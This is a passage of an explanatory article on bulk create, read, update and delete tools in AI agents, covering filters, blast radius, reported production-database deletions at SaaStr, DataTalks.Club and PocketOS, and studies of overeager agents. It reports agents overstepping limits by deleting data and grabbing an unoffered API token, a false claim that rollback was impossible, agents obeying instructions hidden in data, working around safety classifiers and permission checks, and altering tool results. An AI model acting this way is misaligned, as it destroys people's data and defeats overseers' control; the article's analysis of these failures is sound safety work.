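# Bulk create, read, update and delete tools in AI agent systems: how much one call can damage, and the safeguards that limit it

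## What a bulk tool is, and why a model makes it riskier

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function in other software that, for example, sends an email, reads a file or changes a row in a database. Many tools act on one record at a time, but a bulk tool can act on many in a single call, sometimes on every record a company has. Programmers have used bulk operations for decades to load catalogues, correct prices and clear out old accounts, and these operations usually work as intended. When one goes wrong, the damage extends to every record selected and is usually complete before anyone notices.

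Companies now let agents run these operations, and in at least three reported incidents in 2025 and 2026 an agent deleted a production database. People disagree about what should limit the damage: the model's own judgment, the tool, permissions, a human approver, or a way to undo the change.

### How an agent calls a tool

The model acts on the database only by writing tool calls, which are text containing a tool's name and a set of arguments. The harness, meaning the software around the model, passes each call on. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents react to failed calls, describes the rest of the cycle: the software runs the call, appends the result to the conversation, and sends the whole history back to the model for its next response. The model learns whether a call succeeded or failed only from the text in that history, so if the text omits half the records,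 the model has no other way of finding out.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents discover and call tools, describes tools as "model-controlled". A person states a goal, and the model picks the tool and fills in the arguments. In ordinary software, a developer writes a dangerous argument in advance and can test it, whereas an agent writes it during the task, often for a single use.

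### Selector and operation

A bulk call combines an operation (create, read, update or delete) with a selector, the part of the call that determines which records it acts on. The database company MongoDB offers agents a typical set through MCP: `insert-many`, `find`, `update-many` and `delete-many`, along with `drop-collection` and `drop-database`, which remove an entire collection or database by name. Google also has an agent tool for MongoDB, which its *mongodb-delete-many* page describes as a "bulk destructive operation". That tool reports how many documents it deleted only after deleting them, and returns an error if the number is zero.

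A selector is either a list or a filter. With a list of identifiers ("customers 17, 204 and 3391"), the call cannot touch more records than the list contains. A filter is a condition that the database checks against whatever the table holds when the call runs, so the same filter may match three records today and three thousand next month. Manning's *Criteria-based deletion*, a textbook chapter, explains that deleting by list requires the caller to already have the identifiers, while deleting by filter requires only a description.

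Google's API design rules separate deletion by list from deletion by filter. The rule for batch deletion, which Butter republishes, requires a list of names and forbids matching by filter. Google's *Criteria-based delete* permits a separate "purge" method for users who must remove thousands of records, but advises most services not to offer it, because deletion is generally irreversible and a filter makes it easy to delete many records by accident. The caller must supply a filter, and a service that allows deleting everything can require an explicit asterisk.

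Other tools treat an empty or missing filter as a request to act on every record. According to MongoDB's manual, an empty filter deletes every document in the collection. The company's agent tool also makes the filter optional. Glama's directory of MCP servers reproduces the tool's code on its *delete-many* page, and the confirmation message for a call without a filter reads "All documents".

A filter can end up empty by accident. Prisma is a library that turns program code into database queries. Prisma's *Null and undefined* explains that the library leaves out any condition whose value is `undefined`, so by default a request to delete users whose identifier is `undefined` deletes all users. Updates and reads behave the same way. An AND over no conditions matches every row, while an OR over no conditions matches none. In TypeORM, a similar library, a search for rows with a null user identifier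 returns the entire table. An agent could easily produce such a call by copying an identifier from an earlier lookup that found nothing.

### The customer table

Suppose a company keeps a table of 50,000 customers, of which 312 are test accounts. Someone asks an agent to clean up the test accounts. The agent writes a filter for records that contain "test", ignoring capitals, and it matches 1,140 records. These include all 312 test accounts, but the other 828 are real customers whose records contain the word "contest" or the surname Testa. If the call arrives without the filter, it matches all 50,000.

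These figures are illustrative, but loose matching is common enough. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific tools. One tool's search returned similar matches instead of exact ones, so it could not distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it.

The bad filter is hard to spot from its results. It covers every test account, so a person who checks afterwards that the test accounts are gone will find that they are. Nearly three quarters of its matches are wrong, but they make up only 2.3% of the table, so nothing looks empty. Switching to a list does not remove the mistakes if the agent builds the list by running the same filter, because the 1,140 identifiers will include the same 828 wrong ones. However, someone can read the list, and it will not grow before the call runs.

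### What each operation damages

A bad create produces duplicate records or unwanted messages. An import that runs twice leaves two copies of every row. A company that mistakenly sends 828 paying customers a notice that "your test account will close" cannot recall it.

Reads don't change data, but they can disclose private information and cost money. With the bad filter, an export of "test data" for an outside contractor contains the details of 828 real people. With the empty filter, 50,000 rows go into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once, and the company pays to process them.

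A bad update corrupts data silently. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked agents to raise the totals on orders from Turkish customers by 10%. An agent that gets the country condition wrong leaves a table with the right number of rows and a plausible total in each. If an agent runs the update twice, the totals rise by 21%. Unless someone saved the old values, it may be impossible to tell from the table which rows changed.

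People tend to notice deleted data sooner than corrupted data, because something is visibly missing, but they can rarely rebuild it from the data that remains.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents involving coding agents, reports data loss in 31.1% of the incidents it analysed, breaches in 18.5%, and direct financial loss in 48 cases. In one of those cases, an agent spent $2,400 over six months on an oversized database for 35 megabytes of data. These figures give a rough idea of how common such harms are. The categories overlap, and incident reports probably undercount silent corruption because they favour harm that somebody noticed.

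The Model Context Protocol (2026) has labels that correspond loosely to these distinctions. A tool's author can mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or interacting with the outside world. An unlabelled tool is assumed to be destructive and unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, and none of them covers the number of records a call can affect, so a tool that deletes one customer can have the same labels as one that deletes 50,000.

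### What changes when a model writes the call

People write bad filters too, and a script will run them as written. A model can also fail in ways that a script can't.

A model has to infer the scope of a request. "Clean up the test accounts" doesn't specify whether to include a demonstration account or an employee's own. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Each agent left a different set of files, and three deleted the only copy of production passwords and keys. The researchers also ran 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs in which the agent overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% with one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% with another. The size of the effect depends heavily on the scenarios. When the researchers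 also varied the wording and files at random, the 17-point gap shrank to 2.6 points.

Agents also lose track of which environment they are in. Companies usually keep a staging copy of their systems for testing, next to the production copy that customers use. Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models against nine database systems, including Valkey, where a connection always starts in database 0. They put production data in database 0 and staging data in database 1, and told the agent so. In 23 trials, an agent that meant to empty staging ran the command that empties the current database without first switching to database 1, and wiped production. The researchers chose this layout, and a different one would have prevented those losses. But the command has no written selector, so it empties whichever database the connection points to, and someone reading the call can't see which one that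 is.

An agent can also mistake a partial result for a complete one. Tools often return records a page at a time, and in the typical error Singh and colleagues describe, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports on them as if they were the full set. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested this by injecting faults into the tools of four agents. When the fault was a truncated but plausible result, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, but the best of them still failed this way in 27.2% of such runs. The same error can do much more damage in a bulk call than in a report. If an agent must delete every customer who is not on a list of active ones,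 and it has fetched only the first 1,000 names, it will delete the other 49,000.

After a failed call, an agent may try again. This is mostly helpful for reads. Kaynar and colleagues found that, in runs where a fault persisted, agents gave wrong answers 20.7% of the time when they retried the visibly failing call at most once, and 7.0% of the time when they retried it three times or more. The persistent agents usually ended by admitting that the data were unavailable. Retrying is dangerous for writes, because the service may have created the records or sent the emails even though the call timed out, and a second call could do so again.

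An agent can also lose the user's restrictions during a long session. When the history approaches the limit of the context window, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary can omit those restrictions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, prompted only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the restriction. *Governance Decay* (2026) measured the same kind of reversal across seven model families, with agents doing after compaction what they had refused to do while the policy was still in their history.

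Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that compaction summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suspect that a model writing a summary keeps only what it needs to continue, which doesn't include prohibitions. Bulk reads make this worse because a large result fills the context window and brings the next compaction forward.

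An agent may also follow instructions embedded in the data it reads. In another of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to summarise the five most recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction to delete the cancelled orders. In some trials the agent obeyed it. On the PostgreSQL database with default permissions, this accounted for 11 of the 21 trials that lost original records.

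The trials in that study were also fast, with a median of 11 seconds and a mean of 26 for a session of up to 15 turns on a single laptop. A person watching the screen can hardly read a filter in that time, let alone work out what it matches.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of a call or session is the most it can affect if it is wrong. It depends on what the tool and the permissions allow, not on what anyone intends. In the customer table, the user wants to delete 312 rows and the bad filter deletes 1,140, but the blast radius of a delete tool with an optional filter is all 50,000 rows, because a call can omit the filter.

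For a session, one has to count calls as well. If each call can touch at most *b* records, the session makes *k* calls, and the table holds *N* records, then the session can reach

min(*N*, *k* × *b*)

records. Suppose the company caps its delete tool at 100 records per call. The blast radius of one call falls from 50,000 to 100, but 500 calls still empty the table, and at one call per second they take a little over eight minutes. Even a tool that deletes one customer at a time gets through all 1,140 matches of the bad filter in under two minutes, if the agent writes a short script that makes ten calls per second. A limit of 15 calls per session, combined with the cap of 100, would leave 1,500 records within reach, which is still enough for every one of those matches.

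Someone can stop a loop halfway, which isn't possible with a single large call, though stopping leaves the table half-finished. The formula underestimates the possible damage from creation, because the size of the table doesn't limit how many items can be created. After 500 calls that each send 100 emails, every customer may have had one, and the 501st call starts sending second emails.

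## What happened in the reported incidents of 2025 and 2026

Agents deleted the production databases of SaaStr in July 2025, DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and PocketOS in April 2026, and the owner of each has described how it happened. None of the owners had asked the agent to delete anything in production. All three got their data back, but two of them did so only because a hosting company held a copy that the owner couldn't see.

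### SaaStr and Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a company for founders of software businesses, was using Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an agent. He had been working with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had also told it to stop changing the code, eleven times in capital letters by SaaStr's count.

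The agent ran queries that came back empty, and then ran what SaaStr calls "destructive commands" against live data. Those commands removed 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr doesn't print the commands, so it's unclear whether one call or several did the damage.

The commands reached live data because the development and live versions of the app shared a database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the chat, and SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce one.

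Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, but the Fast Company article credits Replit. The Stack found the rollback feature documented in Replit's quick-start guide, which mentions that a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the false answer may have been a bad guess. Within 72 hours Replit announced that it would give each app separate development and production databases.

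### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, gives the fullest timeline of any of these cases.

The tool involved was Terraform, which creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. It uses a state file, which lists the resources it manages, to determine what to create or destroy.

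On 26 February, Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The rest took about an hour:

1. Grigorev had the agent run Terraform on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building it all again.
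2. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to find and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the current one.
4. The agent got stuck deleting the duplicates individually and announced that it would run `terraform destroy` instead. Terraform had created the resources, it reasoned, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.

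The reasoning was fine for the earlier state file, which covered the duplicates, but a file describing the production platform had since replaced it. `terraform destroy` takes its targets from the state file, so the same command removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers. Deleting the database also deleted its automated snapshots.

Grigorev couldn't find a usable backup in his AWS console. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot he couldn't see. They restored the data from it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He hadn't turned on deletion protection, kept a backup that Terraform couldn't delete, or tested a restore from end to end. He had also let the agent run the command without first reading a list of what it would remove.

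### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing routine work in staging when it ran into a credential problem. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) and creating it again. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, the agent searched for an API token, a key that authorises requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of one volume, which held the production database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production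 Data* that it took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete volumes. Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agrees. The token had the broadest of Railway's access levels, and although narrower ones existed, the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to pick. Deleting a volume from Railway's dashboard left 48 hours to undo it, while the older API route that the agent used deleted at once. (Railway has since added the delay there too.)

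Crane reported that the call had also deleted every backup of the volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of a disaster such as losing a data centre. Railway told ABC News that its engineers restored the database from those copies (reported in Hoodline, 2026). The 30 hours that press reports often give for the disruption is the span of the timeline in Crane's post. He announced the recovery on 27 April, more than two days after the deletion, in a message that Tom's Hardware reproduces.

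The call was also dangerous when a person made it. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer found two volumes attached to one database and tried to remove the spare with the same `volumeDelete` request. The customer's post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, describes picking the wrong volume and deleting the production data, and doesn't mention an agent. In the PocketOS case, the agent also went looking for a token that nobody had given it for the job.

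### Cases with less evidence

The fourth well-known case is from February 2026. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, "mistakenly deleted emails" belonging to an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026). The paper's one-sentence mention omits what the director had asked for, how many emails were deleted and whether they were recovered, so we can't tell from it which safeguard was missing.

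In July 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the post. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database, hosted on Supabase, and allowed it to run commands. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

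Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from an outdated folder of changes. Two tables were missing afterwards because the folder had no record of them. Backups and other sources saved part of the data. The command's name does not suggest deletion, so a reviewer could easily have approved it.

In September a developer reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers the claim, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds detail. The developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test folder in which 614 subfolders were really links to the live files.

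*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that a cleanup script the agent had written didn't recognise the links and followed them. The script deleted about 55,550 files, at about 540 a second, when it was meant to delete only about 7,300. It also destroyed the copies stored in Git, the version history a developer would normally use to restore files.

The Swedish television case is probably not an agent incident. On 14 October, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated a claim from unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing of any AI involvement. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed the same day.

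Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved. The raw footage survives, and the season has to be edited again. TV4 isn't neutral, but a named executive and an investigation are stronger evidence than anonymous sources.

| Case | Task | What ran | What it reached | Missing limit | Recovery |
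|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Build an app for a contacts database | Unspecified destructive commands | About 2,400 records | A separate development database | Rollback |
| Meta director's email, February 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | An unknown number of emails | Unclear | Unclear |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Delete duplicate cloud resources | `terraform destroy` with an old state file | The course platform, its database and snapshots | Deletion protection, a review, an independent backup | AWS restored a hidden snapshot |
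| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | `volumeDelete` on one volume | The production database | A narrower token, a delay before deletion | Railway restored an off-site copy |
| Supabase website, July 2026 | Rework a website | `prisma migrate diff` aimed at production | All 22 tables | A separate test database | Partial |
| Project files, September 2026 | Rebuild a test folder | A script that followed links | 48,218 live files | A test folder isolated from live files | Unclear; local Git copies destroyed |
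| Swedish season, October 2026 | Unclear | Human error, according to TV4 | The finished edit | A working backup | New edit from raw footage |

### Many records, or one container

Only some of these incidents involved bulk calls, meaning calls that use a selector to pick out many records. The September script is the clearest example. Like the bad filter for test accounts, it selected far too much, and 87% of the files it removed were live.

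PocketOS lost its database in a different way, when the agent deleted a single volume and everything stored in it. A preflight count, the number of items a selector matches before anything changes, would have been 1. An explicit maximum, above which the tool refuses the whole call, would have allowed the request even if Railway had set it to one volume per call. In the formula for a session's reach, min(*N*, *k* × *b*), deleting a container makes *b* equal to *N*, so the first call deletes everything.

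The Supabase case also belongs with the containers, because Prisma empties whatever database it receives as its scratch copy. `terraform destroy` falls between a container deletion and a bulk call. It worked through a list of resources, as a bulk call does, but one of them was a database with nearly two million rows in a single table. A count of the resources might have made Grigorev suspicious, since he had already caught one mistake that evening by noticing that a list was too long.

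The best-known incidents therefore provide little evidence about loose filters, which may be because the damage from them is harder to notice. When an agent deletes a volume, the service goes down and the owner finds out within minutes. The bad filter for test accounts wouldn't take the service down, and the company might never connect the missing customers with the agent.

### How reliable the accounts are

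Most of these accounts come from the people who suffered the loss, or from companies defending a product. The PocketOS incident is the best documented because its two sources had opposing interests. Crane was publicly blaming Railway, but both agree on the call, the token and the volume. Grigorev is the only source for most of his account, but he gives times and row counts, and he blames himself. The July and September cases each come from a single Reddit post.

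The agent's own explanation adds little evidence about the cause. Crane emphasized a written "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, but it may not describe what led to the call. The agent at SaaStr was wrong even about whether a rollback would work, which could be checked. Hua and colleagues argue that an agent's account isn't enough to settle a claim for damages. They cite an investigation of a different incident, which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts examined.

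Incident databases can leave the first account of an incident uncorrected. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss", although the data was recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* states that Grigorev lost those years of data, which he didn't. The OECD labels both texts as AI-generated. Using such entries to count permanent losses will produce too high a total.

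Near misses are rarely reported. Grigorev's cancelled Terraform run is publicly known only because a disaster followed within the hour. In an interview for *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit described another near miss, in which AI-written code looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database if anyone had released it.

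Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the largest count, with 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, including one for guarding agents, so it benefits from a high count. The count covers damage in general, a much broader category than damage from bulk operations.

Even a perfect count wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many calls went well. If those 188 cases came from a million risky calls, about one call in 5,300 went wrong, which would be alarming for a tool that a company uses every day. If they came from a billion, the rate was about one in 5.3 million, which might be better than what people manage.

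### Five explanations for one incident

People who accept the same facts about PocketOS still disagree about what went wrong. Each explanation puts the limit in a different place.

One explanation is that the model failed. It had safety rules and broke them, and Abdelwahab stresses that nobody had told it to delete a database. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests (evals) for it. On this view, the remedy is an agent that stops and asks when a credential doesn't work.

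Crane also blames Railway, because its API carried out an irreversible deletion without a confirmation step. The report in the AI Incident Database makes the same criticism. Railway replied that the API handled the request like any other authenticated command, and that scripts rely on this behavior.

The same report compares the token to root access, the unlimited rights of a system's administrator. This places the fault in the permissions but doesn't settle who was responsible, since Railway issued a token that was too powerful and PocketOS left it in a file that the agent could read. In a FreeBSD forum thread about Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one commenter asks who would give an agent enough control to delete vital data along with its backups.

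Others point to the lack of human review. Nobody at PocketOS saw the request before it ran. Grigorev concluded that by letting the agent run Terraform he had "removed the last safety layer", and he now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. Nolan notes that Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but that some developers prefer to let it continue without asking, to save time.

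The last explanation is that a deletion became a crisis only because the backups were inadequate. The report in the AI Incident Database criticizes Railway for keeping snapshots where the same deletion could destroy both them and the original data. Vanlightly, writing about SaaStr, also asks what happens after an AI has gone wrong. Recovery can also depend on the provider's help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, had lost part of a production database and had to ask the company to check for an off-site copy like the one that had saved PocketOS.

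Companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud had an outage after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Amazon called it "user error". Being blamed has limited financial consequences for vendors. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and that Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund as a goodwill gesture.

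PocketOS would have kept its database if the agent had stopped when it hit the credential problem, if the token had covered only domains, or if someone had read and refused the request. If the API had delayed the deletion by 48 hours, as the dashboard did, Crane could have undone it himself. Any one of these would have been enough, so the incident can't show which one a company should rely on.

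## The case for relying on the model's judgment

The PocketOS agent could have stopped when its credential failed and asked someone what to do. People who favor relying on the model's judgment want agents to do this reliably. Their main argument is that only the model can take into account what the user is trying to achieve.

Suppose one agent deletes 312 test accounts and another deletes 312 paying customers. Both calls use the same tool, table and permissions, and both have a preflight count of 312. A maximum of 500 records per call would allow both, and a maximum of 100 would block both. The first call is right only because someone asked for the test accounts to be deleted, and that request is in the conversation, which is available to the model but not to the database.

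Fixed limits also hinder legitimate work. If 4,000 customers ask a company to erase their data, the company has to delete 4,000 records, which takes 40 calls if each call is limited to 100. Someone who does this every week will probably raise the limit, which also lets a mistaken call delete more records.

Judgment can also cover dangers that nobody listed in advance. A rule about delete commands wouldn't have caught `prisma migrate diff`, and a limit on the number of items wouldn't have prevented the deletion of the PocketOS volume, but a model that knows what those commands do could have caught both. It could also use the other safeguards without being required to. Before deleting 1,140 "test" accounts, for example, a careful agent would read twenty of them and, if one belonged to a customer called Testa, ask before continuing.

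A model's judgment can fail because the model learns the user's purpose, and everything else about its situation, from text that may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Similarly, an agent that wrongly believes it is connected to a staging environment may delete all the production data through a decision that would have been reasonable in staging. Cases like the four Anthropic describes seem to be rare in testing, since it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

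### How developers train and test for it

A language model learns to work as an agent partly by attempting practice tasks and receiving a score for each attempt. If the score depends only on whether the task is completed, deleting whatever is in the way does not lower the score, and training may reinforce it. A developer can correct for this by also scoring side effects, so that a run that finishes the task but destroys a file the user needed gets a low score.

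Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model, says the company trains it toward the values in a written constitution. The company that uses the model can add its own rules to the prompt, such as "ask before doing anything you can't undo". But a rule in the prompt can disappear in compaction, and the PocketOS agent broke several that it had. Training is meant to make the model cautious even when its prompt contains no such rule.

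Developers test the result by watching how the model uses tools in a simulated workplace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, prompted by an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, of whether a model goes beyond what it is permitted to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The test resembles the PocketOS case, where the agent also went beyond its task after hitting an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that in realistic browsing and office tasks, the newer model was "significantly less likely" to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

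Anthropic's results are more mixed. It calls the problem "reckless" action, which *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of its earlier system cards, defines as ignoring explicit or common-sense safety constraints. Anthropic found such actions "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. Unnecessary refusals also fell, so the model hadn't become safer just by doing less. But in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. An analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Improving such a model means getting it to give that awareness more weight, rather than teaching it more about databases.

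Anthropic also has figures from real use of Mythos 5.1, released in September, inside the company. Monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. This behavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. The figure counts attempts to get around controls, so it doesn't include mistakes such as a wrong filter in a deletion the user asked for.

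The same card reports results for attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, using a benchmark whose harms include data destruction. Against Fable 5.1, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 tries.

In a tougher test on coding tasks, an attacker that had trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 56.87% of attempts before Anthropic added its separate detection of hidden instructions. Anthropic's safeguards had diverted about 64% of the requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. A company that chooses a model for its judgment may therefore be relying on a different model for some requests.

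There are reasons to discount these tests. All Things How reports that in an earlier Anthropic assessment, the model's output referred to being tested in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the general audit, but more often in the simulated test of destructive actions. A model that identifies a task as a possible test may act more carefully than it would in real use. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects to both companies drawing broad conclusions about alignment from simulations of mundane tasks. That objection matters less for bulk tools, because the damage happens during mundane tasks. A deletion test with realistic tables would be more useful here than a general claim about a model's values.

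### The Overeager Coding Agents study

Qu and colleagues ran the most detailed independent test of how agents behave when a request leaves the limits unstated. They call an action overeager if the user's prompt didn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read something sensitive. In symbols, an action *op* is overeager if

*op* ∉ *A*, and either Δ*W* ≠ ∅ or Δ*R* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅

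where *A* is the set of authorized actions, Δ*W* is what the action changes, Δ*R* is what it reads, and *S* is a list of sensitive places fixed in advance, such as the history of typed commands. An agent that only talks about deleting a file isn't overeager, and neither is one that reads an ordinary file.

In one run, a user asked an agent to deploy a service to staging. The agent searched the command history for a database password, copied it into a settings file, and deployed the service. Like the PocketOS agent, it took a credential nobody had offered it, but an ordinary capability test would still pass the run.

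The researchers wrote 101 starting scenarios of 24 kinds, including cleanup, data destruction and credential hoarding. They made five variants of each and discarded five duplicates, which left 500. Every scenario contains traps, which are forbidden actions that a fixed rule can detect from the agent's logs and from snapshots of the files before and after the task. To check the traps, the researchers scripted a cautious, a moderate and an overeager way of doing each task. They kept a scenario only if the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one didn't and the task could be finished without setting off any.

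They then ran four products with six models, in 15 combinations and about 7,500 runs. Three of the models ran in all four products:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

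The percentages under the models are the share of runs with at least one overeager action. The other combinations paired each company's models with its own product. GPT-5.3-Codex took overeager actions in 13.8% of runs in Codex CLI. In Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 16.9% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 13.9%.

The choice of product affected overstepping more than the choice of model. On the same tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The model's judgment evidently depends on the software around it, which weakens the case for relying on the model alone. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so its low rate of overstepping didn't come with less completed work.

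Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues, which they contrast with the permissive design of the other three. But they had turned off the products' confirmation prompts, so a person refusing bad calls can't explain the low rates. Something else in the design of OpenHands must be responsible, and the study doesn't isolate it.

The 27.7% figure is less reliable than it looks. The detailed results for that combination show at least one critical violation in 8.8% of runs but list only 14 critical violations in total, which is possible only if there were at most about 160 runs, not 500. The rate would still be far above the one for OpenHands. All the rates may also be slightly too high. Two people rescored 50 of the runs and flagged 19, while the rules had flagged 25. The six extra all came from one kind of scenario with a faulty rule.

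The overall rates are a poor guide to bulk deletion because agents overstep more in some kinds of task than in others. In a repeat of the experiment with newly generated scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 8.0% of cleanup runs, Codex CLI in 9.3%, OpenHands in 20.0% and Gemini CLI in 36.0%. In the data destruction scenarios, Claude Code and OpenHands never overstepped, Codex CLI did in 2.7% of runs and Gemini CLI in 12.8%. These figures rest on as few as 25 runs, and the mix of models differs between products, so they can't be used to rank the products. They do suggest that an agent that seems safe overall can still overstep in cleanup tasks.

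The scenarios mostly involve small folders of files. They test whether an agent takes actions it shouldn't, which is only part of what can go wrong when an agent applies a filter to 50,000 rows.

### Stating the scope in the prompt

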